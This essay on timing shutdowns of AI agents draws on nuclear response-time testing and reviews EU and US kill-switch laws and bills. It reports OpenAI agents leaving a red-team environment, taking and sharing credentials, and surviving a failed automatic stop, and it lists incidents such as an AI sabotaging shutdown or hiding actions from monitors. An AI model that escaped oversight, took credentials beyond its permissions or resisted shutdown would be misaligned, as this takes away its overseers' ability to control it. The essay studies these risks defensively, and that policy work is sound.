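The specifications allow a plant to measure the response in "sequential, overlapping, or total steps", as long as the steps cover all of it. A plant might time the sensor in one test, the electronics and logic in another, and the breakers in a third. Each test has to start at or before the point in the chain where the previous one ended, or a slow part between them could go unmeasured.

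To time a temperature sensor in a laboratory, technicians move it suddenly from air into flowing water at a different temperature. AMS's *LCSR Testing* (2022), from a company that sells such tests, defines the response time as the time the reading takes to cover 63.2% of the change. For a simple sensor, the share covered after t seconds is

1 − e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the response time. A sensor with a response time of 4 seconds therefore needs about 12 seconds to show 95% of the change. For an AI shutdown, timing how long it takes until most services reject the agent's credentials would similarly leave out the slowest ones.

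Some delays appear only in a working plant. For example, the thin pipes that carry pressure to a transmitter can become blocked and slow its response. A 2019 article in Nuclear Plant Journal describes a way to time the transmitter and its pipes together, using the small natural fluctuations in a running plant. The author's firm sells such tests.

AI teams can similarly measure logging delay using ordinary commands, by comparing when each command ran with when the monitor received its record. They can do this all day without staging an incident. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in August that detection after the fact would not be enough, and live monitoring that receives its logs late can only detect problems after the fact.

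Nuclear plants commonly measure response times during refuelling, about every 18 months. In *Issue 120*, the NRC considered testing protection-system components in general every 6 months instead of every 18 to make them more reliable. It also considered switches that would take one of four channels out of service for testing while any two of the other three could still trip the reactor.

US plants no longer have to measure the response time of every part. The industry wanted to avoid an expensive test that often required specialist contractors, but it also had evidence from more than 4,200 measurements at 39 plants. An industry study of those measurements found no pressure sensor that had become unacceptably slow. Several had failed in other ways, and calibration or other routine checks had found those failures. In 1995 the NRC agreed that plants could use an assigned time for approved pressure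 sensors and add it to the measured times for the rest of the chain. In 1998 it accepted a similar approach for the electronics in Westinghouse plants.

That case doesn't carry over well to AI. A fault that slows a pressure sensor usually also makes its readings wrong, so calibration catches it. But an agent's log can be accurate and still arrive ten minutes late, so checking its accuracy wouldn't reveal the delay.

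### Timing a stop for AI agents

The shop could test its shutdown in these steps:

1. **Set up a test agent.** Give it the same kinds of access as the real agents and let it request a $20 refund every second to an account the shop owns. A low setpoint for this agent means that a few refunds are enough to trip it.
2. **Start at the sensor.** The clock starts when the test refunds pass the setpoint. Pressing the stop button would test only the later stages.
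3. **Leave something behind.** Before the trip, the test agent schedules a refund for the next hour, starts a sub-agent and copies its token to another machine.
4. **Record each stage.** Note when the monitor raises the alarm, when it orders the stop, when each service revokes access and when the last refund succeeds. All the clocks must agree, or a stage can appear shorter than it was.
5. **Wait for the leftovers.** If the scheduled refund goes out an hour later, the agent had not stopped.
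6. **Repeat under worse conditions.** Run the test at night, at weekends and when the system is busy. If people have a part in the shutdown, don't warn them.

Stopping the test agent shows whether the chain works, but it is easier than stopping all twenty real agents. The shop could practise the larger stop on a copy of its system, then combine the results with live tests of the separate parts. Those tests must overlap, because if one ends when the monitor records its decision and the next begins when the credential service receives the request, neither covers a message stuck between the monitor and the service.

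A test report should give the slowest time, the number of runs and the number that never stopped, because an average hides the runs that matter most. A failed stop has no finishing time, so it can easily be left out of the average. OpenAI's automatic stop on 20 September would have been left out for this reason, although it was the most important result of that incident.

A few runs are also unlikely to include a really slow one. The chance that n independent runs include at least one from the slowest 5% is

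1 − 0.95ⁿ

If one stop in 20 is unusually slow, ten test runs have only a 40% chance of including a slow one, and it takes 59 runs to raise that chance to 95%. A test that involves no people could run every night and reach 59 runs in two months. Few teams would wake their staff 59 times, so for human-initiated shutdown the slowest time in a handful of drills is probably too optimistic.

The NCSC suggests running autonomous agents only during office hours at first, then also on nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. A timed night drill is good evidence for that decision. A team can hold the drill while the real agents are off.

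Eighteen months between tests would be far too long for a system that changes every few weeks. The shop should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the monitor, an agent's permissions or the lifetime of a token. Nuclear practice is similar even for sensors with an assigned time. The industry study recommended timing a new or refurbished sensor before installation, and again after work that could damage the fine tubes in some models. Some sensors also have adjustable damping, which smooths out brief fluctuations but slows the response. Unless the setting is locked, technicians should time these sensors after every calibration. An AI monitor's averaging period is a similar setting. Lengthening it from one minute to five to reduce false trips may also delay a real trip by several minutes.

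### What companies have published

Public measurements of how quickly organisations can stop their agents are scarce, and most come from companies with an interest in the result. OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds for Control Room and NVIDIA's figure of milliseconds for Sentry cover only the stop, not the time taken to detect a problem beforehand.

The roughly two and a half hours OpenAI needed on 20 September are more informative because they include human actions and a failed stop. This is a single case, and the figure also comes from OpenAI, though the company had little reason to exaggerate the delay.

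Outside testers could make such figures more credible. CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security companies, has launched a standard for firms that test AI systems. An owner who hires such a firm should ask it to time a shutdown from a test signal at the monitor to the agent's last successful action.

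## What laws and bills require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require a manual stop in many AI systems from December 2027. In the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act and the AI Emergency Button Act would require developers of advanced models to build a way to stop those models. California's governor has ordered state agencies to work out whether the state should require one too.

| Text | Who starts the stop | How quickly | What must stop | Who checks that it works |
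|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | No time limit | One high-risk system | Usually the company that made it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company, on its own or on a government order | "As soon as practicable" after an order | The model's output, users' access or the whole system | The government, after an order |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | No limit in its sponsor's description | Advanced models sold in the US | Not covered in its sponsor's description |
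| California's order | Still open | Still open | The most advanced models | An independent organisation, on an ongoing basis |

Neither Article 14 nor the AI Kill Switch Act sets a numerical time limit for a stop, and neither requires or forbids an automatic stop.

### The European stop button

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure. Whoever oversees such a system must be able to interrupt it through "a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A company may add an automatic cutoff but must still give the overseer a way to stop the system.

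The article also calls for overseers to stay aware that they may rely too much on the system's output. It does not require the company to show that overseers can act in time. The same button would satisfy the wording for a system that ranks job applicants badly, where overseers may have days to press it, and for one that controls part of a power grid, where they may have only seconds.

These duties were to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Many of the agents discussed so far would usually fall outside Article 14, because writing code and answering a shop's customers are not high-risk uses. The act also exempts most testing before a model's release.

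### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill, H.R. 9917, covers an AI system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

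The bill text that Lieu's office published would require the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to write rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Companies would then have to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model or moving its users to an earlier version.

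DHS could order a company to act once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

- an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a system hiding its actions or abilities from a monitor
- a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The third and fourth could come before any physical harm, so the government could sometimes act before a disaster, but only after an incident. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes the power more broadly, as one to slow or stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

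The bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the Hugging Face break-in began during such a test, so the bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. Lieu's office claims the bill does address this problem. A court could agree, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left that environment. A sentence stating that an escape ends the exemption would remove the doubt.

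The bill requires a company to do three things "as soon as practicable" after an order: preserve the model and its records, notify users and confirm that it has complied. It sets no separate deadline for the stop itself, though DHS could presumably write one into the order.

After the company confirms compliance, DHS must verify it through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. DHS may investigate earlier, but the bill does not require anyone to test the shutdown before an emergency. The bill also excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown failed when it was needed could argue that it had 30 days to repair the fault.

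Violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it violates the emergency provisions. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher penalty would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day, so it would lose less money by paying a $20 million penalty than by losing a day's sales, although the government could also go to court.

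The bill had at least eleven cosponsors from both parties by 5 October, according to the unofficial tracker PolicyRisk. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which someone would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is unclear what their AI legislation will look like.

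### The Senate bill and California's order

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, says his AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill on 16 September and that Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. Fast-tracking requires every senator's consent, so Paul's objection stopped the request but did not defeat the bill in a vote.

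Two days later Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's order, which gave state agencies until 16 November to report on whether a kill switch is feasible but does not impose one (The Korea Times, *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). On 23 September Newsom announced the experts who would help (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that their recommendations could lead to a special session of the legislature, and that Newsom had vetoed a bill containing a kill switch requirement two years earlier.

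Unlike the House bill, California's order tells the agencies to consider having an independent organisation verify "on an ongoing basis" that the switch works (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). If that verification included timed tests, it could reveal a slow or broken switch before an emergency.

The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, might restrict what California can do. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas that include outside audits. Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, has since outlined a version that would keep more protective state laws in place.

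### How long a government order would take

The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. DHS would then have to establish what happened, consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, and issue an order. Nobody has used the procedure, so most of the figures below are guesses:

| Stage | Fast case | Slow case | Basis |
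|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports the incident | 1 hour | 15 days | Fast case: guess; slow case: the bill's deadline |
| Agencies consult and DHS decides | 4 hours | 3 days | Guess |
| Order reaches the right people | 1 hour | 1 day | Guess |
| Company carries out the stop | 35 seconds | 10 days | OpenAI's Control Room; OpenAI's shutdown in July 2026 |
| Total | About 6 hours | 29 days | |

The order would therefore have its full effect between about 5 hours and two weeks after DHS learns of the incident.

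Even in the fast case, an order would come far too late to prevent a deleted database or a wrongful payment. It would also come too late to contain most network intrusions, since ReliaQuest and CrowdStrike found that intruders reach a second machine in about half an hour on average. An order could still limit harm that continues for days, such as when criminals use a released model to break into one company after another. It could also stop an agent that is slowly corrupting medical records, if someone has noticed.

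The six-hour estimate assumes that the company reports promptly and complies at once. Such a company would probably have stopped the system already. A government order matters more when the company disagrees that there is a danger or has a commercial reason to keep the system running.

The reporting deadline in a shutdown law can matter more than the speed of the switch. OpenAI let its test continue after the alert of 27 June, and an outside authority might have helped. If the bill had been in force and had covered the test, OpenAI could have waited until 12 July to report to DHS, a day after the agents first took credentials from Hugging Face. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a separate proposal by Moran, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which has a seven-day limit. That would have moved the deadline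 to 4 July and given the government a week to act before the agents took the credentials.

The FRONTIER Act would let the government act before an incident occurs. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Judging a risk before seeing the harm may take officials longer and lead to more unnecessary interventions.

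A legal power to order a stop and an automatic cutoff cannot replace each other. The cutoff acts when nobody has time to decide. A government order could be used against a company that sets the threshold too high or restarts the system too soon, which the cutoff cannot prevent.

### Objections to a mandate

One objection, raised in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026), is that businesses relying on a model would lose it without warning. Rand Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and he proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the idea because another study could cause further delay. In The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*, Kennedy calls his own bill imperfect but necessary.

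The House bill addresses part of Paul's objection. Its thresholds exclude small developers, an order must be proportionate to the incident, and DHS must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. But a clinic whose software runs on a covered model could still lose that software, and a backup that was planned but never set up would not help.

Under the House bill, each company would carry out a shutdown order on its own systems, and the government would have no central switch, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Marlin, a commentator quoted by Computer Weekly, objects that stopping a model does not undo what it has already done, such as gaining a foothold in another company's network. Criminals can also run open or foreign models that no US order can reach. Both problems limit what a mandate can achieve, but neither justifies letting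 a large company operate without a working way to stop its models.

Marlin's other warning, which is harder to answer, is that a shutdown mechanism at every major AI company would attract anyone who wants to steal it, forge an order or demand a ransom. If the companies keep the switch, a thief who broke into DHS could not stop a model directly, but a convincing forged order might still work. Companies could call DHS back on a known number before complying. That would take a few minutes, which hardly matters in a process that takes hours but would be too slow for an automatic cutoff that has to act within seconds.

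The government could misuse the power, for instance to punish a company it dislikes. The House bill requires a report to Congress after an order and gives the company 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider or 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. A request to DHS does not suspend the order. DHS has five days to answer, and its silence counts as a refusal, so an unjustified shutdown could easily last a week. Lieu's office replies that the government already stops models without a procedure designed for the purpose. In June the Commerce Department used export law against two Anthropic models, an approach the office calls awkward.

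The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make US companies less competitive, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a press report on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, answers that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". The comparison is fair for customers who would not use an agent that nobody can stop, but it leaves out the disruption caused by unnecessary shutdowns.

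### A requirement modelled on nuclear practice

A law that followed the nuclear rules would start from the time available for each harm. It might say:

1. For every serious harm that a system's permissions allow, the company must state how much time there is to prevent it and how it measured that time.
2. Unless drills show that the people on duty can act in time, software must block, delay or stop the harmful action without waiting for them.
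3. People must have a manual stop that works even if the monitor has crashed or the agent does not cooperate.
4. The company must time the whole stop, from the first sign of trouble to the last effect, and repeat the test after any change that could slow it. An outside examiner must see the slowest result and every failure.

OpenAI's current arrangements would not meet the second rule for every harm. In July its agents shared stolen credentials 26 minutes after taking them, but its staff may spend 30 minutes checking a severe alert. OpenAI would have to show that an automatic stop acts sooner, or make stolen credentials useless to other agents. Under the fourth rule, OpenAI would have had to report the automatic stop's failure on 20 September to the examiner.

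There are serious arguments against copying the nuclear approach. The developer of a model often does not know which tools its customers connect to it, so it cannot state how much time is available for a shutdown. A customer knows which tools are connected, but a company as small as PocketOS has no staff for overnight drills. The law would have to divide the duties, requiring the developer to guarantee how fast it can cut off the model and the customer to limit what the agent can reach.

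A reactor's owner also works from a list of accidents that engineers have studied for decades. A similar list for an AI agent would be incomplete from the start, so a company could comply with the law and still miss a serious danger. Knight Capital similarly passed its own compliance review despite a danger that the review missed.

Requiring automatic shutdown could also cause too many false trips. If the law punished only missed trips, companies would set their thresholds low and leave their customers to bear the interruptions. If companies also had to report false trips to the same examiner, the examiner could see this happening, but the reports would not establish how many false trips are acceptable.

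There is also no well-founded time limit to put into a law. British regulators use 30 minutes as a convention, and the US regulator never adopted a general time limit for operators, even though it had simulator data from trained crews. Hardly anyone has published comparable data for people who supervise AI agents. A fixed limit could also do harm if companies treated it as permission to take that long.

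These objections are strongest against a fixed time limit and a detailed list of accidents, and much weaker against requiring large developers to time their own shutdowns and show the results to an outsider. California's agencies could recommend that requirement without first deciding how fast a shutdown must be, and the results would provide the data needed to set a time limit later.
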